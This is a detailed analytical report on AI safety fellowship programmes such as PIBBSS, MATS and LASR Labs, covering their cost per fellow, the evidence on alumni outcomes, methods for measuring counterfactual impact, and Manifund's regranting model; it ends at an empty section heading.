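A good mentor and a weekly meeting will not teach an ecologist to run experiments on a neural network, and lacking that skill can hold a project back. In 2022, about five PIBBSS fellows worked on the foundations of making current machine learning systems safe, drawing on fields such as evolutionary biology and statistical mechanics. Mentors were less excited about these projects than about the rest, and the ones that went well tended to belong to fellows who already knew some machine learning. More abstract projects, such as those on what makes something an agent, made progress more consistently, and about half of them gained momentum.

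PIBBSS's explanation is that the abstract projects needed less translation. A decision theorist and an alignment researcher already share many concepts, but an evolutionary biologist who wants to explain how a neural network learns must first decide what corresponds to what. Natural selection acts on a population whose members reproduce, whereas training usually adjusts a single network, step by step, to reduce its errors. The counterpart of an organism might be the whole network, some part of it, or nothing at all. The biologist would learn more by deriving a prediction from one of these answers and testing it on a small network than by spending the summer debating which is right. To run that test, she needs somebody who can write the code and recognise when a surprising result is only a bug.

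Five fellows is a very small sample, and the judgements came from their mentors and PIBBSS's own staff. Still, the explanation is plausible, and some later fellows have done work that required experiments. PIBBSS highlights Matthew Clarke, a biomedical researcher who in 2024 studied sparse autoencoders, which are tools for finding features inside a language model. By running them on real models, he found that the features do not occur independently of one another and that a few combinations are far more common than the rest.

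PIBBSS has had trouble providing enough technical support. Feedback from its 2024 round included a need for more help with experiments, but in January 2025 PIBBSS wrote that it would spend further unrestricted donations on more fellows before more technical staff. If the number of engineers stays the same, each additional fellow leaves less engineering time for the others. The choice is understandable, since a fellow is cheaper than a permanent engineer and easier to raise money for, but a larger cohort might be worth less per person than a smaller one with better support.

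### How other programmes differ

The main alternatives are for somewhat different people. The table compares their 2026 terms, using the summer round where a programme has several.

| Programme | Who it is for | Length | Supervision | Output | Pay and benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS Fellowship | PhD students, postdocs and researchers with similar experience, from many fields | About 3 months | Usually an individual mentor, with help from staff | Individual project and symposium talk | London: $4,000 a month and housing support. Cape Town: $3,000 a month, housing, weekday meals and a return flight |
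| MATS | People from many backgrounds and career stages | 12 weeks, with a possible extension | Mentor and research manager | Research project in the mentor's area | $15,000, plus $12,000 for computing, housing, meals and travel |
| LASR Labs | People hoping to join a technical safety team within a year | 13 weeks | Experienced researcher for each team of 3–4, with help from staff | One paper per team | £11,000, plus food, office space and travel |
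| Iliad Fellowship | PhD students, postdocs and similar researchers in mathematics, physics and related fields | 3 months | Mentor, with a research manager from PrincInt | Individual research project | An earlier six-week pilot paid $6,000–15,000 |
| PrincInt affiliate programme | Researchers who can direct their own work | 6–12 months | Help suited to the individual | Progress on their own research agenda | $6,000–10,000 a month if full-time |

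LASR Labs is the most structured of these programmes. Applicants take a skills assessment and an interview, and those who get in choose from projects that supervisors have prepared. The supervisors have mostly come from Google DeepMind, the UK's AI Security Institute and leading British universities. After the first week, each team has 12 weeks to write a paper and submit it as a preprint or to a workshop or conference. LASR says the NeurIPS conference accepted half the papers from its spring 2025 cohort. The programme suits someone who wants practice in the kind of research that safety teams already do. Our ecologist would fit in less easily, because supervisors are unlikely to have prepared a project that needs an ecologist. She would also have to pay London rent out of her £11,000, whereas PIBBSS and MATS help with housing.

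MATS has a much wider range of mentors than PIBBSS, and accepts technical researchers without machine learning experience if they show research potential. In the round that starts in January 2027, MATS will pay fellows $6,400 a month and give those in technical tracks up to $16,000 a month for computing. PIBBSS lists no computing budget among its fellowship's benefits, which matters more to someone who wants to train models than to a philosopher.

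MATS is also better at keeping people on. Fellows can apply for another 6 to 12 months at $7,680 a month, and MATS says more than 80 per cent of applicants succeed, so the first 12 weeks can serve as a trial. PrincInt's nearest equivalent, its affiliate programme, is not actively taking new people. A fellow who leaves Cape Town in February with a promising result may have to look for money elsewhere. Feedback on the 2024 round included a request for more structured support afterwards.

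Iliad runs separate programmes for teaching and research. Its Intensive is a month-long course in technical alignment for people with strong backgrounds in mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science. Those who do very well may go on to the Iliad Fellowship, which took place in London from June to August 2026 in collaboration with PrincInt. Both programmes grew out of a six-week residency. PIBBSS and Iliad hoped that researchers would leave the residency with donors willing to fund new research groups or further projects, a more ambitious aim than a finished paper. PrincInt advertised pay for the residency at $6,000 to $15,000, depending on experience, so the most experienced researchers could earn more in six weeks than a PIBBSS fellow earns all summer.

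A programme can also run without an office. AE Studio, a technology company with its own alignment team, runs the *AIAF Fellowship 2026* with the AI Alignment Foundation. The fellowship is online apart from a final event in Los Angeles. Fellows get $12,000 for eight weeks and free computing, and a research manager works with each team every day. This is much closer supervision than a weekly meeting, but AE Studio sets the direction of the research and wants people with a strong machine learning background. PIBBSS would find this model hard to copy because its fellows work on such different questions that a manager could not follow them all so closely.

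### What affiliates get

The affiliate programme is for people who have already found a research direction. When PIBBSS announced it in late 2023, it expected to hire two to six people over the next six months. Applicants filled in a form and usually had one or more interviews. PIBBSS might also contact their references or set a task lasting two to five hours. It judged applicants partly on how much they could benefit from its help, so an excellent researcher with a secure post and a good engineering team might not have been a strong candidate.

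Affiliates can live anywhere, and part-time affiliates can keep another job. Under the original terms, each had a contact at PIBBSS, typically with a call every two weeks, and wrote a report on progress and plans every three months. They also attended a retreat about every three months. PIBBSS would review their work after six months and could extend the arrangement to a year, or in rare cases offer a year from the start. It hoped eventually to create permanent posts.

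Pay began at $5,000 a month, with more for exceptional candidates. PrincInt's *Affiliate Program* now gives a range of $6,000 to $10,000 a month for full-time work, again with more for exceptional candidates. Affiliates can also get engineering help and money for conferences and computing.

### The cost of 20 fellows

PIBBSS estimated in early 2025 that each additional fellow would cost $30,000. The stipend accounts for $12,000 of that at the 2026 London rate. The other $18,000 presumably goes on housing, food, travel, office space and retreats, though PIBBSS did not itemise it. The Cape Town stipend is $3,000 lower, which saves $60,000 for a cohort of 20, not counting any difference in rents and air fares.

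The $600,000 for 20 fellows is the cost of adding people to an existing programme, so it probably leaves out much of the cost of choosing fellows, finding mentors and running events. PIBBSS warned that its figures were approximate and might be too high because larger cohorts cost less per person.

The staff needed for the 2023 round give a rough idea of how much to add for staff costs. A PrincInt operations job advertised for 2026 paid $80,000 to $100,000 a year, mostly for planning events. One and a half jobs at $90,000 would cost $135,000 a year, or $67,500 per round if the same people ran two. PIBBSS said in early 2025 that $20,000 would keep the organisation running for another month, which comes to $240,000 a year. Charging all of that to one fellowship round would overstate the round's cost, because the organisation does other things, but it gives a reasonable upper figure for basic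 running costs.

| What the calculation includes | Cost for 20 fellows | Cost per fellow |
|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS's estimate for additional fellows only | $600,000 | $30,000 |
| The same, plus 1.5 staff for six months | $667,500 | $33,375 |
| The same, plus 1.5 staff for a year | $735,000 | $36,750 |
| The same, plus a year of basic running costs instead of the separate staff costs | $840,000 | $42,000 |

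A fellowship therefore probably costs between $33,000 and $42,000 per fellow, before payroll taxes and the salaries of any engineers who help. A small cohort would cost more per fellow because fewer people share the staff costs. PIBBSS lists 12 fellows for 2024, one of them part-time. Staff costs of $135,000 add $11,250 per fellow in a cohort of 12, compared with $6,750 in a cohort of 20. Spreading these costs over more fellows may be one reason to run two rounds a year with the same staff.

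An affiliate costs more in total than a fellow but less per month. PIBBSS's early-2025 figure for an affiliate was $50,000 for six months, or about $8,300 a month, compared with $10,000 a month for a fellow. The $600,000 that pays for 20 fellows would support 12 affiliates for six months each. Most of the money for an affiliate goes on salary, while much of a fellow's $30,000 seems to go on bringing people together in an expensive city. But PIBBSS could only spend the whole sum on affiliates if it already knew 12 researchers with good ideas, and the fellowship is one way it finds them.

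The affiliate estimate is probably out of date. PIBBSS earlier asked donors for $35,000 per affiliate for six months, made up of $30,000 in salary and $5,000 for other expenses. At current rates, six months' salary is $36,000 to $60,000, so an affiliate would cost $41,000 to $65,000 with the same $5,000 for other expenses.

### What other programmes spend

These figures are hard to compare with those of other programmes, because most published numbers cover benefits rather than full costs. In summer 2026 MATS offered each fellow $27,000 in pay and computing, not counting housing, meals, travel or staff. The 12-week programme starting in January 2027 offers about $18,000 in pay and up to $44,000 in computing in a technical track. A fellow who used the full allowance would cost MATS about $62,000 before housing or a research manager, though few may use that much. The autumn 2026 round lasted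 about ten weeks and was cheaper, with MATS advertising $5,000 a month in pay and $8,000 for computing.

The Cooperative AI Foundation, an outside sponsor, reports that it gave $34,147 for two MATS participants in 2024–25, or about $17,000 each. That is little more than half the cost per participant at PIBBSS, but the two figures cannot be compared directly, because the foundation does not say which expenses it covered and MATS may have paid the rest from other grants.

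It makes more sense to count LASR Labs' costs by paper. A team of three or four receives £33,000 to £44,000 in stipends to write one, not including the costs of food, travel, the office and staff. PIBBSS pays a single fellow $12,000 in London for a project that may not become a paper. LASR's approach costs more per project, but several people can check one another's work and carry on if one is ill.

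None of these budgets includes mentors' time, which may be the scarcest thing a fellowship uses. If each of 20 fellows met a mentor for an hour a week over 13 weeks, the meetings alone would take 260 hours, or six and a half working weeks that mentors could otherwise spend on research. PIBBSS had 14 mentors for 20 fellows in 2022 and 11 for 18 in 2023. In 2023 it let a few fellows work without a mentor if they had a strong idea and had shown they could work independently. Most mentors seem to think the time is well spent. Of the ten who answered a survey in 2022, eight said mentoring was at least as good a use of their time as what they would otherwise have done. In 2024, eight out of nine said they were somewhat or pretty likely to want to mentor again.

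## Do fellowships bring in researchers who would not have come otherwise?

A PIBBSS fellow costs roughly $33,000 to $42,000, plus mentors' time. Donors mainly want more people working on AI safety, and a fellowship adds a researcher only if the fellow stays in the field and would not have entered it otherwise. Programmes publish a good deal about whether fellows stay, but very little about what those fellows would have done without the fellowship.

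### What programmes report about their alumni

PIBBSS reports that at least 73 alumni went on to later positions, but it doesn't say how many alumni there are in total, when it made the count or how it traced them. It also counts a wide range of positions, including university jobs and independent research. Most fellows come from universities, so the 73 could include a postdoc who spent a summer on AI safety and then returned to unrelated research.

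LASR Labs told applicants for summer 2026 that 90 per cent of earlier participants had gone on to work in AI safety or security. It didn't say how many people that was, how many participants it had heard from, or what counted as work in those fields. For instance, it's unclear whether the figure includes the alumni who do safety research as PhD students.

Such gaps are normal. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, checked what 17 programmes publish about their results. She is an evaluation specialist who is new to AI safety and has no stake in any of the programmes. Only two programmes gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims, and none had chosen its measures of success before a cohort began. LASR's 90 per cent appeared only in recruitment posts. The Talos Fellowship gave the numbers behind its 70 per cent (58 of 83 alumni), but did so in an appeal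 for donations.

MATS publishes more data than most fellowships. When it invited applications for summer 2026, it said that about 80 per cent of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, and that it had supported 446 fellows. Its latest alumni survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 respondents. MATS gives no response rate, but if it surveyed all 446 fellows, about 28 per cent responded. It warns that respondents were mostly engaged and successful alumni, and treats the results as an upper bound.

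The analysis is also inconsistent. In the summary, the share of respondents working at AI safety organisations ranges from 50 to 80 per cent or more, depending on the cohort. But the accompanying cohort figures range from 83 to 100 per cent, or about 95 per cent overall.

| Source | Claim | Out of how many | Response rate | Definition of success | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIBBSS | Over 73 alumni in later roles | Not given | Not given | A role in government, a safety lab, academia or independent research | Mid-2026 |
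| LASR Labs | 90% | Not given | Not given | Work in AI safety or security, not defined | Early 2026 |
| MATS, call for applicants | About 80% | Unclear; 446 fellows in total | Not given | Working directly in AI safety or security | Around January 2026 |
| MATS, alumni survey | About 95%, from the cohort figures | 106 respondents from recent cohorts | Not given | Works at an AI safety organisation, by the respondent's own account | Third quarter of 2025 |

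An outside count gives a similar result. In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked up 647 current and former participants of nine fellowships, including 31 from PIBBSS, and judged that 80 per cent of alumni were working in AI safety. He had no formal definition of this and describes the result as directional, but he didn't rely on survey responses and had no programme to advertise. Most people who complete one of these fellowships probably work in the field afterwards, at least for a while.

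### Research that PIBBSS credits to its programmes

Besides jobs, PIBBSS points to papers as results. The best known is Gabriel Weil's proposal on tort law, which he began as a fellow in 2023. Ordinary damages can't deter a company from risking a catastrophe if it could never pay for the harm or if nobody would be left to sue. Weil therefore wants courts to award punitive damages for that risk when an AI system causes a smaller harm. Suppose a system does $10 million of damage in an incident that also carried a one-in-a-million chance of causing $100 trillion in harm. The expected cost of that risk is $100 million, so a court might add roughly that much in punitive damages.

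PIBBSS says only that Weil did the initial work during the fellowship. As an assistant professor of law, he could have written the paper without a stipend, and other lawyers were already writing about AI and liability. PIBBSS may have given him the subject, or people to argue with about catastrophic risk. If so, without the fellowship he would probably have written about something else, and another scholar might have made a similar proposal a few years later. Weil could say more about this than anyone, but he has since joined PIBBSS's board and would not be an independent source.

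Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan also began their project in the 2023 fellowship, and presented it in 2024 at AAMAS, a conference on systems of interacting agents. They built software agents that assume their neighbours share some set of rules and work out the rules by watching. For example, an agent that sees hungry neighbours leave fruit on a tree can infer a rule against picking it. Zhi-Xuan was a PhD student at MIT in a group that studies this kind of inference, and would presumably have continued that research anyway. PIBBSS seems to have added the collaboration and a summer to work on it. Without the programme, this paper probably wouldn't exist, but a related one might.

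Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and Guillaume Corlouer compared what happens inside language models when the models lie and when they tell the truth. This study is PIBBSS's strongest claim to credit, because the two started and finished it as affiliates in early 2024. A workshop at ICML, a large machine learning conference, accepted it the same year. But PIBBSS picks affiliates who can already direct their own research, and such people are more likely than most to find another funder.

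Some results take much longer to appear. A project by Sandbrink and colleagues on how learning systems explore began in the 2022 fellowship and appeared at a cognitive science conference in 2024, so a donor who judged the first cohort after a year would have missed it.

### Why a placement rate can't show an effect

If 80 per cent of a programme's fellows find jobs in AI safety, perhaps 10 per cent would have done so without it, or perhaps 75 per cent. The placement rate is the same in both cases, so a donor can't find out which is true by counting alumni more carefully.

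The higher figure is plausible for a selective programme. MATS made offers to about 120 of some 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, or about one in 18. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, applications had grown about twentyfold in three years and admission was nearly as competitive as Harvard's. People who get in have usually already shown a good deal of skill and interest.

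Thomas-Walters adds a second condition, which programmes discuss even less. If a fellow gets a research job that she would never have applied for without the fellowship, but the employer would otherwise have hired somebody just as good, the fellowship has changed who does the job without adding anyone to the field. MATS's alumni survey gives some reason to take this seriously. Asked how MATS had helped, 32 respondents mentioned better skills, 30 a stronger CV and 21 a reference from their mentor. Better skills improve a fellow's research, whereas a stronger CV and a good reference mainly help her beat other candidates, although they also save employers some of the screening.

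How much this matters depends on whether employers are short of candidates. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete research fellowships in 2026, and Żurek thinks the shortages of senior mentors, grantmakers and experienced managers are worse. Others who run programmes say that safety organisations still compete fiercely for the few candidates who are both skilled and well informed. Employers could help settle the question by recording, for each alumnus they hire, what they would have done if that person had not applied. The only organisation Thomas-Walters found that comes close to this is the careers charity 80,000 Hours, which notes that in 15 of its headhunting placements, the employer had not otherwise been considering the person it hired.

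### Asking alumni what they would have done

The easiest way to estimate a programme's counterfactual effect is to ask its participants, and several AI safety programmes do. In an earlier MATS survey, from about 2024, 78 per cent of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Ten per cent said MATS had brought publication forward by more than six months, and another 14 per cent by one to six months. Only 46 per cent of alumni replied, and the 78 per cent is hard to interpret because it combines "probably" with "possibly", which could mean even a very small chance.

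In the same survey, 30 per cent said they would have taken part without a stipend. Thomas-Walters suspects that people this keen would have entered the field anyway. That may be right, but they might still have needed the mentor. Their answer is a reason to question the stipend more than the programme, because it shows that they did not need the money to take part.

Individual answers can be more informative than percentages. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, says Apollo would not exist without MATS. Jesse Hoogland, who runs Timaeus, thinks his group's research agenda would probably have emerged anyway, but more than a year later. In *Alumni outcomes*, published by the Cambridge programme ERA, a former fellow says the programme had a big counterfactual effect on a project and on how the team publicised it. All three are probably sincere, but people are poor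 at imagining careers they did not have, and programmes choose which testimonials to print.

PIBBSS's best testimony comes from Fernando Rosas, a specialist in complex systems with more than 125 scientific papers. He had looked at AI safety from outside and seen no way to do the kind of work he wanted. He says this changed after he attended a PIBBSS retreat in 2024, and he later became an affiliate. MATS or LASR might not have reached an established scientist who had tried and failed to find a way in. But a place at a retreat costs far less than three months in London, so his story is better evidence for the retreats than for the fellowship.

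Programmes can also record people's plans before they start, rather than rely on memory later. BlueDot Impact did something like this for an online course on AI alignment that its staff ran in 2022. Of the 342 people admitted, 18 were already working on AI safety. By 2024 the number was 123, an increase of 105. BlueDot checked the application forms and found that 20 of the 105 had expressed no interest in a career in AI safety. It believes that most of those 20 would not be in the field without the course, and that the course helped the other 85 get there sooner or do better work.

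The course cost £440 a student, or about £150,000 in total. That is roughly £1,400 for each of the 105 and £7,500 for each of the 20, so a generous reading of the data can differ from a strict one by a factor of five. BlueDot's method can still credit the course with too much, because people who apply for a course on AI alignment are already curious about it. PIBBSS could copy the method at almost no cost, because its applicants already write personal statements.

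### Comparing fellows with applicants who just missed

A stronger design compares applicants who were barely accepted with those who were barely rejected. Suppose interviewers score applicants out of 100 and accept everyone with at least 70. Someone who scores 71 is hardly better than someone who scores 69, and on another day their scores might have been reversed. If applicants just above the cut-off later enter the field much more often than those just below it, the programme is the most likely reason. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design because they look for a jump in outcomes at the cut-off.

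The comparison works only if scores near the cutoff depend partly on luck, and in AI safety they seem to. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher who rated 60 junior researchers as newcomers and again later. The average rating barely changed, but the changes in individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. One of the two researchers who eventually did best was initially rated below average.

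Thomas-Walters proposes checking who is working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the decision. A researcher could find most of this on LinkedIn and in conference proceedings, without asking rejected applicants to fill in a form. The programme would still need consent or another legal basis for using their data. None of the 17 programmes in her audit has published such a comparison. ML4Good, which runs short training courses, said in response to the audit that it would aim to include a comparison group for its next cohort.

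Some evaluations may exist in private. Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote in the same discussion that Coefficient Giving had conducted several detailed investigations of MATS's impact and shared none of them publicly. He would like to see a good independent evaluator for AI safety, but doubts that people who understand the field well enough would be easy to hire. MATS is working on a new impact analysis of its own, and its vacancy notice *Impact Analyst* (2026) was open in September.

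### What near-miss studies of science funding have found

Economists have used this design to study research funding for years. In *The Impact of NIH Postdoctoral Training Grants on Scientific Productivity* (2011), Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren examined all applications made between 1980 and 2000 for postdoctoral fellowships from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. They compared winners and losers whose scores were close to the funding line. A fellowship led to about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of around 20 per cent.

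In a companion study of standard NIH research grants, worth roughly $1.7 million each, the same economists again found only about one extra publication, this time a 7 per cent increase. They suggest that researchers who just miss an NIH grant often get money elsewhere and do much the same work.

In *The Matthew Effect in Science Funding*, Thijs Bol, Mathijs de Vaan and Arnout van de Rijt (2018) followed recent PhDs who had applied for early-career grants in the Netherlands. Over the next eight years, those just above the funding cutoff received more than twice as much further research funding as those just below it, a gap of about €180,000. They found no sign that winners received more because of what they had achieved with the first grant. Winning itself seemed to be an advantage, and unsuccessful applicants also applied less often afterwards.

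*Early-Career Setback and Future Career Impact* (Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang, 2019) compared about 1,200 junior scientists who had narrowly won or narrowly missed an NIH grant. Those who narrowly missed had a more than 10 per cent chance of permanently disappearing from the NIH system. But those who carried on later wrote more highly cited papers than the narrow winners, and the departure of weaker scientists did not fully explain the difference.

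The closest match to a fellowship that has been studied may be Start-Up Chile, a government programme that brings founders of new companies together for a few months. *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Juanita Gonzalez-Uribe and Michael Leatherbee, 2018) found no evidence that the programme's money and shared office helped on their own. Companies that also received training and regular coaching did significantly better.

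### How far these findings apply to a three-month fellowship

The NIH result is encouraging but comes from a much bigger intervention. An NIH postdoctoral fellowship can pay a salary for up to three years, and its winners were already committed to medical research. The PIBBSS fellowship lasts three months and aims to change what people work on. It could conceivably have a larger effect, since an ecologist may never have considered AI safety, but the NIH study provides no evidence of that.

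The Dutch study shows how the effects of a little luck can grow over a career. A PIBBSS place might help someone win a grant, which then helps her get a job. This is good for the fellow, but some of the money the Dutch winners received would otherwise have gone to other scientists. Funding for AI safety is growing fast, so one researcher's grant may now come less at another's expense, but mentors' time and senior posts are still scarce.

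Evidence from Start-Up Chile suggests that donors should care more about PIBBSS's research managers and engineers than about its stipends and desks. This is weak evidence, because founding a company differs from doing research, but it is consistent with PIBBSS's trouble providing enough technical support.

Near-miss studies of AI safety programmes would face problems that the NIH studies did not. One is that some rejected applicants apply again. According to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. Others join a different programme, and Clay found that about a fifth of the people in his dataset had done at least one other fellowship. If someone just misses PIBBSS and goes to MATS, a comparison measures how much better PIBBSS is than MATS for that person. This helps a donor choose between the two,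 but it will understate what fellowships achieve as a whole.

Admission also depends on more than a single score. For its main empirical track, MATS weighted research skills at 50 per cent, technical execution at 35 per cent and soft skills at 15 per cent, then sent roughly the top 600 applicants to its mentors, who ranked them. Comparing applicant number 590 with number 610 would reveal little, because number 590 probably didn't get an offer either. It would be better to compare the last applicants each mentor accepted with the first ones left on the waiting list.

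Small cohorts are another problem. Suppose 60 per cent of fellows and 40 per cent of near misses end up in the field. With 20 people in each group, the margin of error on that 20-point difference is about 30 points either way, so the result would be compatible with a huge benefit or with none. A study needs nearly 100 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference this large. PIBBSS would need about five full cohorts, and more if it counted only the fellows who were narrowly accepted. Programmes would do better to pool their data, as Thomas-Walters recommends, although pooling wouldn't show much about any one programme.

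Someone with experience of selecting participants for ML4Good raised a different objection, that the study would examine the wrong people. In a typical cohort of 15, the programme expects the best three to achieve more than the other 12 combined, and no one as strong as those three narrowly misses a place. Thomas-Walters replies that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help. That is convincing if success means getting a job, but less so if it means founding something like Apollo, which a brilliant person might easily not have done without help. A near-miss study can therefore help a funder decide whether to pay for 25 fellows instead of 20, but it can't settle whether the programme should exist.

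### Choosing at random among near-equals

A lottery would remove most of the doubt about whether the two groups were alike. If 40 applicants are good enough for 20 places, the programme can draw names and follow both the people who get a place and those who don't. On average the two groups will have the same talent and determination, so a difference in what they do later is due to the programme or to chance, and chance becomes an unlikely explanation if enough people take part.

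Charities have run randomised trials where far more was at stake for the applicants. Malengo helps Ugandan school-leavers to study in Germany, and outside economists are running a randomised trial of its programme. Early results cover 318 applicants, 157 of whom got a place, and 81 per cent answered the survey. Malengo (2025) reports that, after adjusting for prices, those with places had an average monthly income $967 higher than the others, who averaged $354. Some still received stipends from Malengo, but the difference in earnings from work alone was $843. This is much more convincing evidence than a survey asking students to guess what they would otherwise have earned.

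None of the 17 AI safety programmes has published a randomised comparison, and Kidd has explained why MATS is reluctant to run one. He thinks AI may match general human abilities within a few years, so a weaker cohort would be a serious loss. MATS's mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and the best of them might leave if fellows were chosen by lottery instead. The most important results, such as new organisations, also take 6 to 18 months to appear.

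The point about mentors is the strongest, and PIBBSS would have the same difficulty because it matches applicants with mentors before accepting them. The others are weaker. If applicants just above and below the cutoff are nearly equal, choosing between them by lot would do little harm. Eighteen months is a long wait for results, but MATS has been running for more than four years, so a trial in its second year would have produced them by now.

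Some people also think it unfair to reject a strong applicant by lottery, though luck already largely decides between applicants who score 69 and 71, and a lottery would at least make that explicit. One participant in the discussion suggested giving those who lose the lottery a certificate showing that they had qualified.

A programme could limit the damage by admitting its clear favourites as usual and drawing lots only for the last places. If PIBBSS accepted 14 people outright and drew six more from a group of 12, each round would add six fellows and six comparable non-fellows to the study. At two rounds a year, it would take about eight years to reach the 95 or so per group needed in the earlier example. Ten programmes doing this together could reach that number in under a year, plus the time needed to see what people in both groups went on to do.

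### The cost of each additional researcher

The cost of an additional researcher depends heavily on the share of fellows who would have entered the field anyway, which nobody has measured. PIBBSS estimates that adding people to an existing round costs $30,000 each, so 20 fellows would cost $600,000. If 12 of the 20 (60 per cent) enter the field, and eight (40 per cent) would have done so anyway, the money has added four researchers at $150,000 each. The table keeps the 60 per cent fixed and changes only the share who would have come anyway.

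| Share who would have come anyway | Additional researchers from 20 fellows | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12 | $50,000 |
| 20% | 8 | $75,000 |
| 30% | 6 | $100,000 |
| 40% | 4 | $150,000 |
| 50% | 2 | $300,000 |
| 55% | 1 | $600,000 |
| 60% | 0 | No additional researchers |

Moving from 20 to 30 per cent adds $25,000 to the cost, while moving from 40 to 50 per cent adds $150,000. A programme whose fellows were likely to enter the field anyway therefore needs a much more exact estimate than one that recruits people from far outside it. This favours PIBBSS if its ecologists and philosophers were less likely to enter the field on their own, but PIBBSS has published no evidence of this.

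If each fellow costs $42,000, the top of the earlier range, the $150,000 figure rises to $210,000. If half the additional researchers take jobs that equally good people would have filled, it doubles. A full-time PrincInt affiliate paid $10,000 a month would cost $150,000 over 15 months, so the fellowship can be a reasonable buy even at that price if the people it brings in stay for several years.

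Kidd objects that this way of counting ignores speed, and getting talented people into the field sooner is MATS's main aim. The same sum can include the time saved if we assume that each additional researcher stays for five years and that each of those who would have come anyway arrives six months earlier. In the 40 per cent case, the four additional researchers contribute 20 years of work and the other eight contribute four, which lowers the cost of a year's work from $30,000 to $25,000. In the 55 per cent case, the cost falls from $120,000 to about $57,000. Speed therefore matters most for programmes that bring in few new people, and it matters even more to anyone who shares Kidd's view of how little time is left.

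### Do fellowships mainly supply staff to AI companies?

Some critics worry that fellowships train people to work for the companies whose products the fellowships are meant to make safe. PIBBSS lists Anthropic and Google among the employers of its alumni, and LASR lists OpenAI. A former fellow who helps one of these companies build more powerful models could bring the danger closer, and the sum above might then count that harm as a benefit.

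The available figures suggest that some alumni go on to capabilities work (making AI more powerful), but that more go into safety. Clay found that most alumni working in AI safety were at non-profits. Replying to a question about his data, he estimated that about 30 of the people he looked up, or 4.5 per cent, worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams. MATS staff have estimated that eight alumni work in safety for every one in capabilities. Both estimates depend on what counts as safety work, which is one of the points critics dispute. A method that makes a chatbot more obedient may also make it easier to sell, and may give the company confidence to release a stronger model sooner.

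Defenders also argue that a new researcher adds more to safety than to capabilities because so few people work on safety. Suppose there are 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, and fellowships add 500 to each group. There would then be seven capabilities researchers for every safety researcher, down from ten. This is reassuring if the concern is how well safety research keeps up, but much less so if it is how many years remain, because the 500 extra capabilities researchers would shorten that time.

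Another reply is that companies behave better when some of their staff understand the risks. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that employees who object, and sometimes resign and speak out, have achieved a lot for the effort involved, partly because companies fear losing talent. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at Anthropic, resigned and spoke out in September 2026. But he says, as quoted in Financial Express' *‘I resigned from Anthropic’* (2026), that Anthropic's staff understand the stakes well and are racing anyway because they trust nobody else to act responsibly. If he is right, sending in more people who understand the risks will not be enough to slow a company down, though it may lead to more public warnings like his.

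Whether it is good for fellows to take jobs at AI companies also depends on what they would have done otherwise. If a machine learning student who would have joined an AI company anyway joins its safety team because of a fellowship, that is probably a gain. If an ecologist discovers through a fellowship that she is good at training models and takes a job making them more capable, the company gains someone it would not otherwise have had. PIBBSS recruits from outside computer science, so it has less reason than MATS to assume that its fellows would have joined AI companies anyway. It could address much of the concern about supplying companies with such people by publishing how many of its 73 alumni work at AI companies, and in which teams.

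## How does regranting work, and has it found projects that other funders missed?

A regrantor can decide to fund a researcher after one conversation, whereas a fellowship chooses people through months of applications and interviews. In 2023 Joel Becker had a regranting budget from Manifund. He learned that Rob Long, an expert on whether AI systems could be conscious, was hesitating even to ask for a desk and access to AI models. Becker found this preposterous and gave him $7,200, which let Long spend five weeks on research instead of applying for jobs. A year later Long founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million, according to Manifund (2026).

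### How the money moves

A donor gives money to Manifund, an American public charity, and can either let it divide the money or name the regrantors who should have it. When it announced its 2025 round, Manifund (2025) asked large donors to add 5 per cent for its running costs, so a $100,000 budget cost $105,000. This is cheap, but on a $2 million round it brings in only $100,000, which doesn't buy much staff time for checking grants.

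Manifund considers the choice of regrantors its most important decision. In 2023 an anonymous donor chose the regrantors with the largest budgets, $400,000 each, and Manifund's staff chose those with $50,000. For 2025 Manifund looked for people with a record of spotting good projects early and time to search for more. It wanted them to know different cities, subjects and organisations. It mostly avoided professional grantmakers, who can already get money to projects they like, but made an exception for Aidan O'Gara of Longview, a philanthropic organisation that rarely considers grants below $200,000.

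The first ten regrantors for 2025 were each to get at least $100,000. They included Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, and Becker, who had joined METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Regrantors who choose well can get a top-up from Manifund or a donor who likes their choices. If Manifund raises $2 million for 2026, it plans to start 10 to 15 people on $100,000 each. With $5 million, it might give $200,000 each to 15 people with a good record and $50,000 each to another 20, leaving $1 million for top-ups and other costs.

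A researcher can post a proposal on Manifund's website, or a regrantor can approach somebody and offer money. The regrantor decides how much to give and writes a public explanation. Manifund's staff then check that the grant is genuine, legal and charitable. They can veto it for any reason, though they usually defer to the regrantor. After they approve it, the money goes into the recipient's Manifund account, and the recipient can withdraw it. An urgent grant can reach a bank account less than a week after the regrantor recommends it.

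Manifund publishes the names of the regrantor and recipient, the amount, the project description and the regrantor's reasons. Outsiders can therefore examine its regrants, but not any that PrincInt makes. Manifund advises people with sensitive projects to apply elsewhere.

In 2026 Manifund also began accepting regrantors who bring at least $50,000 of their own. Manifund provides the legal hosting, gets grant agreements signed and makes the payments, so the donor only has to choose what to fund. It hopes to attract employees of AI companies, some of whom have recently become rich enough to fund projects they could previously only recommend. Regrantors can also lend the money or invest it in a company, and any proceeds return to their account.

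### The Future Fund's experiment

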